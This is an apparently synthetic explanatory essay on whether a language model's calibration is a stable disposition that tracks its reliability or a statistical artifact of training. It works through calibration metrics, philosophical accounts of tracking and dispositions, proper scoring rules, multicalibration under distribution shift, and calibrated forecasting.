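# Calibration in AI models: stable disposition or fitted statistical artifact

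## What calibration means and the two readings of it

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the forecast events happen. A weather service is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which it gave a 70% chance of rain. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). A model can also give a probability that its answer to a question is correct. It is calibrated if its 70% answers are right about 70% of the time and its 90% answers about 90% of the time.

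The match between confidence and accuracy matters most to people who cannot check the answer themselves and must rely on the model's stated confidence. It can arise in two ways. On the tracking reading, the model's confidence depends on its reliability, so if its reliability changed, its confidence would change too, even in new conditions. On the artifact reading, training fitted the confidence to the frequencies in one body of data. The confidence looks the same there as it would under tracking, but it has no tendency to stay accurate elsewhere.

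### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence, in the sense that Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, give the word, is the probability a model assigns to the answer it puts out. A model is calibrated when, for every level of confidence p that it uses,

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

The left-hand side is defined only for a given set of questions, so a model is always calibrated on something in particular, such as trivia or last year's bar exam. Philosophers apply the same concept to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* defines a person's calibration curve as the objective probability y that a claim is true, given that the person believes it to degree x. The person is calibrated if y = x at every point on the curve. According to the entry, these curves vary with professional skill and with circumstances.

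Ten invented answers are enough to show how the usual scores work. Suppose a model gives confidence 0.9 to five answers and gets four of them right, then gives 0.4 to another five and gets two right. Expected calibration error (ECE) puts answers with similar confidence into groups, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

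ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

Here group k holds n_k of the N answers. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is 0.05. Researchers choose how to group the answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, used ten groups with an equal number of predictions in each.

Discrimination is a separate matter: how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever the numbers themselves are. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

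AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong)

Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 of them, the wrong answer does in 2, and the two tie in 10. Counting each tie as half gives (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

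Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

with y_i equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example the five answers at 0.9 add up to 0.85, nearly all of it from the single confident mistake, and the five at 0.4 add up to 1.20. Dividing the total by ten gives 0.205. Lower is better, and a model that always gave 0.5 would score 0.25. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that the best expected score comes from reporting one's actual probability.

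| Confidence given to the ten answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five, 0.4 on five | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.205 |
| The same confidences, halved | 0.275 | 0.71 | 0.281 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |

Halving every confidence ruins the calibration but leaves the AUROC unchanged, which is why Kadavath and colleagues describe AUROC as "indifferent to calibration". The model in the bottom row gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Since six answers in ten are right, it is perfectly calibrated, unlike the model whose confidences vary from answer to answer. But its confidences are useless for finding the four wrong answers. Calibration of this kind requires only the overall accuracy, which somebody else could have supplied.

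A model that varies its confidence can also be calibrated only for a particular mix of questions, though this is less obvious. For example, a model might answer 1,000 questions with 80% confidence in each answer. Half are type A, which it always gets right, and half are type B, which it gets right 60% of the time. That makes 500 + 300 = 800 right answers, so the model is calibrated. If the mix changes to 10% type A and 90% type B, it gets 100 + 540 = 640 out of 1,000 right. Its accuracy falls to 64% while its confidence stays at 80%, even though the model hasn't changed. This kind of difference between the questions a model was tested on and the ones it now faces is called a distribution shift.

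The 80% confidence was wrong for both types from the start. It was 20 points too low for A and 20 points too high for B, and the errors cancelled in an even mix. A model that gave 100% to type A and 60% to type B would also have had an ECE of zero on the test, and in deployment its average confidence would have dropped to 64% along with its accuracy. AUROC distinguishes the two models. Over those first 1,000 answers, it is 0.5 for the model that always gave 80% and 0.81 for the one that gave each type a different confidence.

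Good discrimination doesn't quite settle the matter. The 60% for type B is itself a frequency over a group, and that group may also be mixed. The model might always get three in five of these questions right and always get the others wrong. If type B is split into smaller groups, those may be mixed too. A deeper problem is that the model's accuracy can change after training. If many of the facts behind type B questions change and accuracy on them drops to 30%, a model that has merely learned to recognize type B will still give 60%.

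### Tracking as a disposition

On the tracking reading, this would not happen. That is a claim about what the model would do, and a human case illustrates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-doubt describes a doctor who has just settled on a diagnosis of embolism when a colleague points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. The patient and the test results haven't changed, but she ought to become less confident because her judgment has become less reliable. One approach in the entry treats a believer as a measuring instrument, whose readings deserve only as much trust as the instrument does. If the doctor stayed at 85% because 85% of her past diagnoses had been right, she would have a good record, but her confidence would not be tracking her current reliability.

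The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Knowledge and Scepticism*, Nozick (1988) argues that a person knows something only if their belief is true, they wouldn't believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true. For a model, the relevant fact is its own reliability, and the condition comes in degrees. If the model were right a fraction r of the time on a question, its confidence would be r. Kadavath and colleagues provide a way to measure r for a single question by drawing many answers from the model and calculating the share that are correct.

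In one of Nozick's cases, a man floats in a tank while scientists stimulate his brain, and they give him the belief, among others, that he is floating in a tank. The belief is true, and his being in the tank helped cause it, but he doesn't know it, because the scientists could just as well have given him the opposite belief. Similarly, training can set a model's confidence to 80% because its accuracy was 80%, without leaving anything in the model that would adjust its confidence if its accuracy changed. Showing that a model's past accuracy caused its confidence therefore doesn't show that its confidence tracks its accuracy.

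Philosophers still argue over whether tracking is the right account of knowledge. Barrington's *Where Tracking Loses Traction* (2020) presents 13 counterexamples to Nozick, while *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* defends a variant on which a belief must rest on reasons that would not obtain if the belief were false. This debate can stay open here, because whether a model's confidence follows its reliability is a factual question that doesn't depend on how we define knowledge.

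A disposition is a property that consists in what a thing would do, like the fragility of a glass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes the usual approach, which pairs a stimulus, such as striking the glass, with a manifestation, such as the glass breaking. For calibration, the stimulus is a question and a request for confidence, under conditions where the model's reliability differs from what it was in training. For example, the subject may be new, the prompt may include a helpful document, or an update may have changed what the model can recall. The manifestation is that the model's confidence changes by about as much as its reliability has.

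In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) calls the obvious definition of fragility "simple indeed – but false". On that definition, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. Each way the definition fails has a counterpart in model testing.

Some dispositions disappear when tested. Lewis imagines a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass, ready to cast a spell that toughens it the moment anything strikes it. A test can also create a disposition that was not there before. Asking a model for its confidence can change how it answers, so that the tester measures something that exists only during the test. Including a few worked examples with sensible confidences in the prompt may also produce calibration that ordinary users of the same model will never get.

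Other dispositions are present but masked. A glass in packing material is still fragile, though it won't break when struck. Training a chatbot to sound assured, or limiting its answers to "high" or "low", might mask calibration in the same way. An object can also mimic a disposition it lacks. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it may break when struck if the sound so enrages a bystander that he tears it apart. An engineer who rescales a model's confidences until they fit a set of held-out questions gets the right numbers in a similarly indirect way.

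To repair the account, Lewis looks for a causal basis, some property of the glass that would join with the striking to cause the breaking. On the tracking reading, a model should likewise have some internal property that varies with its reliability and drives its confidence, and experimenters can check for it.

However, defenders of the tracking reading may be tempted to blame every failure on a mask. The encyclopedia describes the same worry about definitions with an "other things being equal" clause, which may reduce to the trivial claim that a struck glass breaks unless it doesn't. To avoid this, a defender has to name the masks before the test or show that the underlying signal is still intact.

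A single confident mistake doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated. Hájek points out in *Minkish dispositions* that a thing may not display a disposition it has, even when the stimulus comes. A perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, so only sets of answers count as evidence about calibration.

How wide a range of conditions must a disposition cover to count as stable? According to the encyclopedia, Manley and Wasserman propose that an object has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of possible cases, where context helps determine what is suitable. Critics reply that nobody knows how to measure proportions among infinitely many possible cases. The same problem applies to "all questions one might ask a model", so anyone who claims that a model's calibration is stable needs to state the range of questions they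 mean. It seems reasonable to require a wider range where mistakes are more serious. A quiz app can tolerate poor calibration on some kinds of questions, but a hospital may be concerned mainly with those weak areas.

The surroundings matter too. Nozick discusses a driver, Henry, who sees a real barn and believes it is a barn. If the region is full of papier-mâché copies, Henry doesn't know it's a barn. If there are no copies around, he may well know, though his eyesight is no better. Similarly, a model's confidence could track its reliability in one deployment but not in another, even with the same parameters.

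### The artifact reading

On the artifact reading, training produced a mapping from features of a question (its topic, wording and format) to a number that matched how often answers were right in the training data. On questions from the same source, the resulting confidence may be well calibrated and may also discriminate well. But the mapping would not respond if the model's reliability changed while those features stayed the same. In the example of types A and B, this reading predicts that confidence stays at 80% and the shortfall is 16 points.

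*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, gives a cruder version, in which a language model "has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right". If that were the full explanation, calibration should be poor from the start, unless the people whose writing the model learned from were well calibrated themselves. This version therefore struggles to explain any model that is well calibrated on ordinary test questions. The serious rival to tracking is the version that can explain such models, in which training fitted confidence to the model's own record of right and wrong answers.

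The choice between the two readings depends on which quantity the training signal followed and how the result generalizes, not on whether the calibration came from training. Everything in a model comes from training, including any tracking ability it may have. Training reshapes a model's dispositions, much as glass-blowers, Lewis remarks, change how fragile a joint is all the time. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) argues along similar lines about emotional dispositions in language models.

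Zare also explains why good test scores cannot settle the matter. A model's outputs under sampled conditions do not identify the disposition that produced them, so two systems can behave identically throughout an evaluation and differ only when someone disturbs them. Zare therefore proposes a matched control, a second system that behaves the same way in the test but does so by a different mechanism. If both respond to the disturbance in the same way, the experiment has not distinguished them. For calibration, a natural control would be a lookup table that gives each question the past accuracy for its topic and format. If a model's confidence behaves like the table's under every disturbance, the experiment provides no evidence of tracking.

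### Positions in between

A model's confidence might track its reliability only over a limited range, for example on factual questions in English but not on program code. This is still a disposition, in the way that a rope holds up to a certain load, and it would be enough for many uses. The practical difficulty is finding where the range ends, because a user sees the same 80% confidence on either side of the limit.

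Another possibility is more awkward for the tracking reading, because it looks like tracking in so many tests. Kadavath and colleagues note in a footnote that a model trained to predict its own successes might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether it can answer the question itself. Judging difficulty is a real skill, and it carries over to new sets of questions. In the running example, a model with this skill would put type A near 100% and type B near 60%, and it would stay calibrated when the mix changed. But the skill involves no self-knowledge. The model's confidence would be wrong wherever its own abilities are unusual, such as on an obscure fact that it happens to have absorbed, or an easy question that it gets wrong.

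*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) argues for roughly this position, because it found little evidence that models predict their own correctness better than another model can. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), a test built from Brazilian university entrance exams, takes the opposite view. It found that models reported more uncertainty on questions they rated as harder, and interpreted this as "human-like metacognitive awareness". A model that could judge only how hard a question is, and not its own ability, would show the same correlation.

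We can distinguish the two accounts by changing the model while keeping the question the same. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*. They trained new facts into models and checked whether the models' judgments of what they could answer changed accordingly, which they mostly did not. The paper also cites the psychologist Koriat, who holds that people infer their feeling of knowing an answer from whatever cues come to mind, rather than reading their memory directly. Since people may track their own reliability through cues, a model's use of cues doesn't rule out that it tracks its reliability too. It does matter whether those cues would change when the model's reliability did. How readily an answer comes might change, but the look of the question would not.

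A model could assess its own knowledge through a mechanism that concerns the model itself but doesn't directly read its state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a case study in which the circuitry that registers whether a name is familiar seemed to operate separately from the circuitry that retrieves facts about it. A model could use the familiarity circuitry to answer questions about what it knows without examining the retrieval. This would work well as long as the names it registered as familiar were the ones it could retrieve facts about. If an update changed only one of the two circuits, the model's self-assessment would be out of date.

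### The internal signal and the reported number

So far "confidence" has covered several quantities that need not agree. One is the confidence implied by a model's next-token probabilities. Another is verbalized confidence, a number the model states in its text. Kadavath and colleagues use two more. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to a proposed answer being correct when shown that answer. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, and usually comes from a small classifier added on top of the model.

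Wagner and Abend use a coin that lands heads 70% of the time to explain why token probabilities and stated probabilities can differ even in a good model. A model trained to imitate text should produce the word "heads" as often as writers do in that context, which may have little to do with the coin. A model trained to give the best answer should put all its probability on "heads", because that guess is right most often. Neither token probability gives the actual 70%, but a model can state it. Token probabilities also depend on wording, because "heads" and "the coin landed on heads" mean the same thing but split the probability between them. Wagner and Abend conclude that asking for an explicit number is the sounder method in principle.

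A stated number can be sounder in principle and still be inaccurate. It is just more generated text, as *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* stresses, and nothing guarantees that it draws on whatever information the model has internally about its chances of being right. The internal signal and the stated number therefore have to be judged separately. An internal signal might track reliability while the stated number is an artifact of how assistants are supposed to talk, which would be masking in the strict sense. The distinction matters in practice because many commercial models don't expose their token probabilities, so their users can only rely on the stated number or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

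### What would tell them apart

Four kinds of test can help answer the question. The most obvious is to test the model on unfamiliar data, but a good result does not establish that the model tracks its own knowledge, because a model that only judges how hard questions are could do as well. Another, which comes from the study of personality, is to change how the questions are asked. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) holds that a measured trait describes a model only to the extent that it reappears with other items, framings and tasks.

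Comparing a model with an outside predictor can test for privileged knowledge, which is information about the model's correctness that is present in its own states and that an outsider with the same question lacks. A strong outsider may predict the model's correctness better simply because it knows more of the right answers, even if the weaker model has some private information about itself. The two therefore need to be similar in strength but differ in what they know.

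Intervention experiments can also mislead. On any of these accounts, something inside the model computes the confidence, so altering internal states at random will change it but prove little. The informative experiment is to keep the question fixed, change how reliably the model answers it, and check whether its confidence changes accordingly.

| Test | Tracking | Artifact | Tracking over a limited range | General skill at judging difficulty |
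|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar data | Confidence moves with accuracy | Confidence stays at the old frequencies, and the error follows from the change in the mix | Calibration holds inside the range and fails outside it | Ranking mostly survives; confidence is off where this model's strengths are unusual |
| New ways of asking | Confidence changes only if accuracy does, barring masks named in advance | Confidence shifts with wording and format even where accuracy does not | Steady inside the range | Mostly steady, since rewording rarely makes a question harder |
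| Outside predictor of similar strength, given the same question | The model predicts its own errors better, most clearly where the two differ in what they know | An outsider trained on the same record does as well | The model has an advantage inside the range only | No advantage for the model |
| Intervention that changes reliability and keeps the question fixed | Confidence follows | Confidence stays put | Confidence follows inside the range | Confidence stays put |

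## What proper scoring rules guarantee and where the guarantee stops

These tests would be unnecessary if training alone guaranteed that a model's confidence tracks its reliability. Developers usually train neural networks to minimize a proper scoring rule, but it takes several further assumptions to conclude that a well-trained network has learned to report actual probabilities and will keep doing so on new questions.

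### Which probability a proper rule rewards

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence q. Under the Brier score the loss is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The reported probability q affects only the first term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. If p is 0.6, reporting 0.6 gives an expected loss of 0.24, while reporting 0.4 or 0.8 gives 0.28. Some plausible rules lack this property. If the loss were the distance between confidence and outcome, an honest report of 0.6 would have an expected loss of 0.48 and a report of 100% only 0.40, so training on that rule would produce overconfidence. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, is proper like the Brier score. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the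 model gave to the actual outcome.

The derivation takes p as given, but p depends on the information available. A model that always answers a question the same way is either right or wrong about it, so with complete information p would be 1 or 0. Any value in between reflects limited information. In the earlier example of question types A and B, p is 0.8 for someone who can't tell the types apart, and 1 or 0.6 for someone who can. Each of these values is the best possible report for someone with that information.

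Extra information lowers the average loss from 0.16 for a flat 80% to 0.12 for the model that separates the types. But the same reduction could come from a cue about the question's topic or a cue from the model's own memory, and the score would be identical. Properness alone therefore doesn't favor the tracking reading over the artifact reading, or over a general skill at judging difficulty.

The guarantee also depends on which questions the model is trained on, because the expected score in training is an average over those questions. A kind of question that never comes up adds nothing to that average, and one that comes up once in a million adds almost nothing, however poorly calibrated the model is on it.

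### What the Brier score is made of

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes forecasting as two separate jobs. The forecaster sorts cases into bins, one for each forecast used, and assigns a number to each bin. In a bin with confidence c_k and accuracy a_k, the average of (c_k − y)² is (c_k − a_k)² + a_k(1 − a_k). This is the earlier identity with the observed frequency in place of p. Averaging over the bins splits the Brier score into a calibration part, which measures how far the assigned numbers are from the observed frequencies, and a refinement part, which measures how mixed the outcomes are within each bin.

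The refinement part splits again. The variance within bins is the total variance minus the variance between bins, so if ā is the overall accuracy and s_k the share of answers in bin k,

Brier = Σ s_k (c_k − a_k)² − Σ s_k (a_k − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

The middle term, called resolution, is large when accuracy differs a lot between bins. The last term depends only on the base rate, which is how often the model is right overall. The table applies the formula to the earlier examples.

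| Confidences | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate term | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers: 0.9 on five, 0.4 on five | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.240 | 0.205 |
| The same confidences, halved | 0.081 | 0.040 | 0.240 | 0.281 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Types A and B: 0.8 on both | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Types A and B: 1 on A, 0.6 on B | 0 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.120 |

To show how calibration differs from sorting, Foster and Hart consider weather that alternates between rain and no rain. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on every rainy day and 0% on every dry day, while another gives 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25. In their view, expertise lies in sorting rainy days from dry ones, because anyone who keeps records can correct the probabilities. If it rained on 40% of the days with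 a 70% forecast, they can change that forecast to 40%.

They also prove that this works using only past data. If a forecaster replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the previous days that had the same forecast, the Brier score falls in the long run by at least the original calibration error, even if an adversary controls the weather. An engineer can adjust a model's confidences in the same way without changing the model. Resolution is harder to add from outside because it requires knowing which cases differ. It is therefore better evidence that the model has information, though that information may be only about the questions.

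### Why an imperfect model can still be calibrated

Real training never reaches the best possible predictor, because it searches a limited family of models and stops short of the optimum. Properness alone therefore does not guarantee a calibrated result. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give a counterexample in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* using logistic regression, a simple method that fits an S-shaped curve. Half the cases are negative and spread evenly between −3 and 1, while the other half are positive and spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a positive is 0 below −1, ½ between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. A smooth S-curve can't follow those steps, and the best-fitting curve is badly miscalibrated even though it minimizes a proper loss within its family, whereas predicting 50% for every case would be perfectly calibrated.

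A loss is strictly proper if reporting the true probability is the only way to minimize its expected value. Under any such loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no rule for adjusting its outputs, such as "whenever the model gives 0.9, use 0.8 instead", would lower its expected loss. If the predictor is calibrated, the events it gives 0.9 happen 90% of the time, so 0.9 is the best number for them. If it isn't, replacing each output with the frequency actually observed for that output lowers the loss. A perfectly calibrated predictor may still be far from the best one available.

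Their main theorem extends this to predictors that are only nearly calibrated. It allows only smooth adjustments, in which the correction changes no faster than the output does. The post-processing gap is the most that such an adjustment could take off the squared loss. Smooth calibration error is the largest average of (y − f) × η(f), where f is the output and η is any smooth function with values between −1 and 1. For every predictor and every distribution,

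(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

The left-hand inequality holds because, if the average product of the errors and some η(f) is β, shifting each output by β × η(f) lowers the loss by at least β². The right-hand inequality follows from expanding the square. A model that always gives 0.6 for a fair coin has a smooth calibration error of 0.1, and moving its output to 0.5 lowers the expected loss from 0.26 to 0.25, a gap of 0.01, or 0.1². By the left-hand inequality, if no smooth adjustment lowers the loss by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

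A state-of-the-art network presumably satisfies this condition, because a few extra layers could compute a smooth adjustment of its output. If such an adjustment would noticeably reduce the loss, further training should have found it. Logistic regression can't compute these adjustments, so it can fail the condition.

The argument also needs the training loss to match the loss on fresh data from the same source. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that earlier image classifiers were poorly calibrated because they fitted small datasets almost perfectly, which made their training loss a poor guide to their loss on new images. Newer models train on so much data that the two losses are nearly equal. Błasiok and colleagues call the link to real networks heuristic and have no proof that ordinary training of a deep network produces a calibrated predictor.

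The theorem explains calibration well but gives little support to the tracking reading, because the adjustments depend only on the model's output, not on the question. A model that gives a flat 80% on types A and B passes the test, since no rule for changing 0.8 into another number would lower the loss on that mix. A model can therefore become well calibrated without any information about how reliable it is on particular questions.

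### When a model knows its own loss

A stricter test allows the adjustment to depend on more than the output. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does a Predictor Know Its Own Loss?*, begin with the fact that every probability carries an implied estimate of its own error. A model that gives probability p to an event should expect a squared loss of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 90% and 0.24 at 60%. They then ask whether anyone can estimate the loss better. Their rivals, called loss predictors, come in three levels:

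- A prediction-only rival sees just the number p.
- An input-aware rival also sees the question, or whatever features the model received.
- A representation-aware rival sees some further description of the case as well. This can be the model's own internal activations, or outside information such as another model's analysis or a human expert's notes.

A rival's advantage is the amount by which its squared error in estimating the loss is lower than that of the model's implied estimate. The key step is an identity. Whether y is 1 or 0,

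(y − p)² = p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)(y − p)

so the implied estimate misses the actual loss by (1 − 2p)(y − p). Suppose a rival changes the estimate by an amount δ, which may vary from case to case. Multiplying out the squares gives

advantage = 2 × E[δ(1 − 2p)(y − p)] − E[δ²]

where E means the average over cases. The advantage can be positive only if the first average is, and then the model's errors y − p don't cancel out when one weights the cases by δ(1 − 2p). This is a failure of multicalibration, the requirement that a predictor's errors average out to zero under every weighting in some chosen class as well as overall. Weighting by membership in a group, for instance, tests calibration within that group.

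A rival's advantage of α implies a multicalibration failure of at least α/2. Conversely, a failure of size β for weightings of this form lets one build a rival with an advantage of at least β². For prediction-only rivals, the weights can depend only on p, so the failure is one of ordinary calibration.

Types A and B illustrate this when the event is "the answer is correct". The model that always gives 80% has an implied loss of 0.16. Its actual loss is 0.04 on type A and 0.28 on type B, which averages 0.16, so a prediction-only rival can't improve on the implied loss as an estimate. An input-aware rival that can tell the types apart can lower the estimate by 0.12 for A and raise it by 0.12 for B, which gives it an advantage of 0.0144. It has no advantage against the model that gives 100% on type A and 60% on type B. But if type B is itself mixed, a rival that can tell its easier questions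 from its harder ones will have an advantage over that model too.

Comparing a model's predicted squared loss with its actual loss can't detect miscalibration at p = ½. The squared loss there is 0.25 whatever happens, so the factor 1 − 2p is zero. A model that always gives 50% therefore predicts its own loss perfectly, even if the event happens 90% of the time. Gollakota and colleagues suggest checking with several proper losses that miss miscalibration at different probabilities.

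Gollakota and colleagues trained six kinds of predictor on two public datasets, about credit default and bank marketing, and compared them with four kinds of input-aware rival. The rivals' advantage grew with the calibration error of the worst-calibrated subgroup. Logistic regression, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and small neural networks were well calibrated overall, and a neural-network rival had almost no advantage over them, even within subgroups. These are small prediction tasks with a few dozen subgroups at most, so the results don't show how a language model would perform.

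On this account, a model "knows" its own loss only relative to a rival: nobody with a given amount of information and computing power can estimate that loss better. A multicalibrated lookup table could pass this test without any introspection. A model computes its internal states from the question, so an outsider with a copy of the model and enough computing power could recompute them. As Gollakota and colleagues point out, the gap between seeing the question and seeing the internal states is therefore purely computational. The model can have privileged knowledge only relative to outsiders who lack its parameters or the computing power to recompute those states.

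If someone with outside information predicts a model's errors better than its own confidences do, that doesn't count against the tracking reading. For example, a hospital that knows a patient's history may predict when an X-ray model will fail, even if the model made perfect use of the image. It is more revealing when a probe that reads the model's own activations predicts the errors better, provided that the experimenter has recalibrated the confidences first. Otherwise the probe might do better only because the model is generally overconfident.

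### What survives a change in the questions

So far both the model and its rivals have faced the same distribution of questions. Now suppose the mix changes while the model's accuracy on each individual question stays the same. Take all the questions to which the model gives confidence v. Let a(x) be the chance that it answers question x correctly, and let w(x) be the question's new frequency divided by its old one. The calibration error of the group on the new data is

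new error = E[w(x)(a(x) − v)] / E[w(x)]

with both averages over the group's old questions. In other words, it is the old error reweighted by how much more common each question has become.

When the mix shifts from half A and half B to 10% A and 90% B, the weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for A and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for B. The flat 80% is off by 0.2 on each type, in opposite directions. The numerator is therefore ½ × 0.2 × 0.2 − ½ × 1.8 × 0.2 = −0.16 and the denominator is 1, which gives the same 16-point shortfall as before.

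Ordinary calibration ensures only that the sum is zero when all the weights are 1, so it puts no useful limit on the error on new data. A group of 100 questions answered with 80% confidence might consist of 80 that the model always gets right and 20 that it always gets wrong. If the new data contains only those 20, accuracy is 80 points below confidence, although the ECE on the old data was zero.

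A model stays calibrated on the new data if it is multicalibrated for the right weights. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) defines multicalibration as a weighted error of zero at every confidence level, for every weighting in a class. If w is in the class, the numerator above is zero. The model that gives A 100% and B 60% meets this condition for all weights that depend only on type, so it stayed calibrated when the mix changed.

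In practice the condition will hold only approximately. Ye and Li (2026) bound the resulting error in *Multicalibration Boosting*. Their bound applies when weighted errors stay below α on the old data. If the shift's weights are proportional to a function h in the class, the average error on the new data is below α/E[h]. For weights outside the class, the bound has an extra term that grows with the distance to the nearest weights inside it. Dividing by E[h] makes the bound looser for rare cases. If a kind of question made up 1% of the old data and makes up all of the new, an α of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.1.

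In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this on real surveys. Their guarantee covers a population's average, not each confidence level. They trained a random forest to predict deaths over 15 years from one US health survey and applied it to another with a different mix of people. The death rates were 27.7% and 17.6%, so carrying over the old average would have been wrong by 10.1 percentage points. The random forest was off by 1.1 points, and by 0.5 after multicalibration. Multicalibration reduced the error from 6.0 points to 1.8 among people aged 18 to 24, whose actual death rate was 2.2%, but increased it from 0.5 to 2.2 among those over 75.

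The same authors then simulated more extreme shifts in voting data. A predictor multicalibrated with decision trees did well when a decision tree also generated the shift, but made considerable errors when a logistic formula generated it. Protection depends on choosing the right class of weights, and whoever trains the model usually doesn't know what shift will occur.

No choice of weights helps with questions that have no counterpart in the old data, because their old frequency is zero and w(x) would require dividing by it. Suppose two models agree on every old question, but on a new kind of question one gives 99% and the other 1%. They have the same Brier score, post-processing gap and multicalibration error on the old data, so we can't use any measurement on that data to decide which model to trust on the new questions.

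Almost every question put to a language model is new in its exact wording, so applying the theorems requires describing questions by broader features, such as topic or length, that old and new data share. The theorems also assume that accuracy for a given description stays the same, which is less safe when the description is broad. Accuracy on "chemistry questions" can easily change when the chemistry questions do, and is less likely to stay the same than accuracy on one exact question.

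Accuracy can also change on the same question when the facts behind it change. Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to this case by letting the weights depend on the outcome as well as the question. The class of weights must then cover the change in outcomes that occurs, but it can't cover every possible change. If one of the weights is the outcome itself, only a predictor that always predicts the outcome exactly can satisfy the condition.

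### Calibration without knowledge

All of this applies to a model that no longer adjusts its confidences. A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast is in a much better position, and the mathematics of that case is a problem for the view that calibration is a sign of knowledge.

As Oakes (1985) summarizes the theorem in Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), a forecaster who updates consistently on a stream of outcomes is certain of being well calibrated in the long run. That certainty comes from the forecaster's own prior beliefs, which may be wrong. Oakes showed that no prior is self-calibrating in Dawid's sense. Put in terms of algorithms, every deterministic forecasting method fails on some sequence (*A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, 2008).

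*U-Calibration* (2023) gives a simple way to construct such a sequence. The event doesn't happen whenever the forecast is 50% or more, and happens whenever the forecast is lower. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, however much the forecaster learns.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster can bring forecasts and observed frequencies as close together as desired, on any sequence of outcomes, by randomizing. The result requires that Nature choose each outcome without seeing how the forecaster's random choice falls. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) stresses that this works even for an uninformed forecaster.

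One such method, forecast-hedging, works roughly as follows. The forecaster gives the chance of rain in whole percentages and keeps a running total of the errors at each, without using weather data such as cloud cover or air pressure. Forecasts of 0% can never have been too high, and forecasts of 100% can never have been too low, so there must be two neighboring percentages, say 37% and 38%, of which the lower has not been too high so far and the upper has not been too low. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, with odds that balance their accumulated errors. If it rains, the upper forecast's accumulated error tends to shrink and the lower one's tends to grow. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. These effects cancel out on average, apart from the one-point gap between the two forecasts.

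Foster and Vohra's method keeps the total calibration error after T forecasts on the order of T^(2/3), so the average error per forecast shrinks like T^(−1/3). Ignoring constants, that is about 0.1 after a thousand forecasts and 0.01 after a million. Mathematicians are still improving this bound, and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026) looks for the smallest provable exponent.

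A good calibration record shows little about what a forecaster knows if the forecaster received feedback along the way. But a deployed AI model with fixed parameters usually gets no feedback, so it can't be using a procedure that depends on it. If the model stays calibrated on unfamiliar questions, its calibration needs another explanation.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, worked out when a coherent forecaster should expect to be calibrated. With feedback, the forecaster always expects to be. Without feedback, and for events the forecaster treats as interchangeable, this holds only if the forecaster also regards the events as independent. Suppose a model has a 75% chance of having mastered a new subject. If it has, it gets 95% of the questions right, and otherwise 35%. The correct confidence in any one answer is 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 35% = 80%, but its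 accuracy in the subject will be either 95% or 35%. A model can therefore use its information perfectly and still be miscalibrated in every individual subject. A fair test has to cover many new subjects, because the results of a thousand questions from a single subject mostly depend on whether the model happened to have mastered it.

### From a proper score to a disposition

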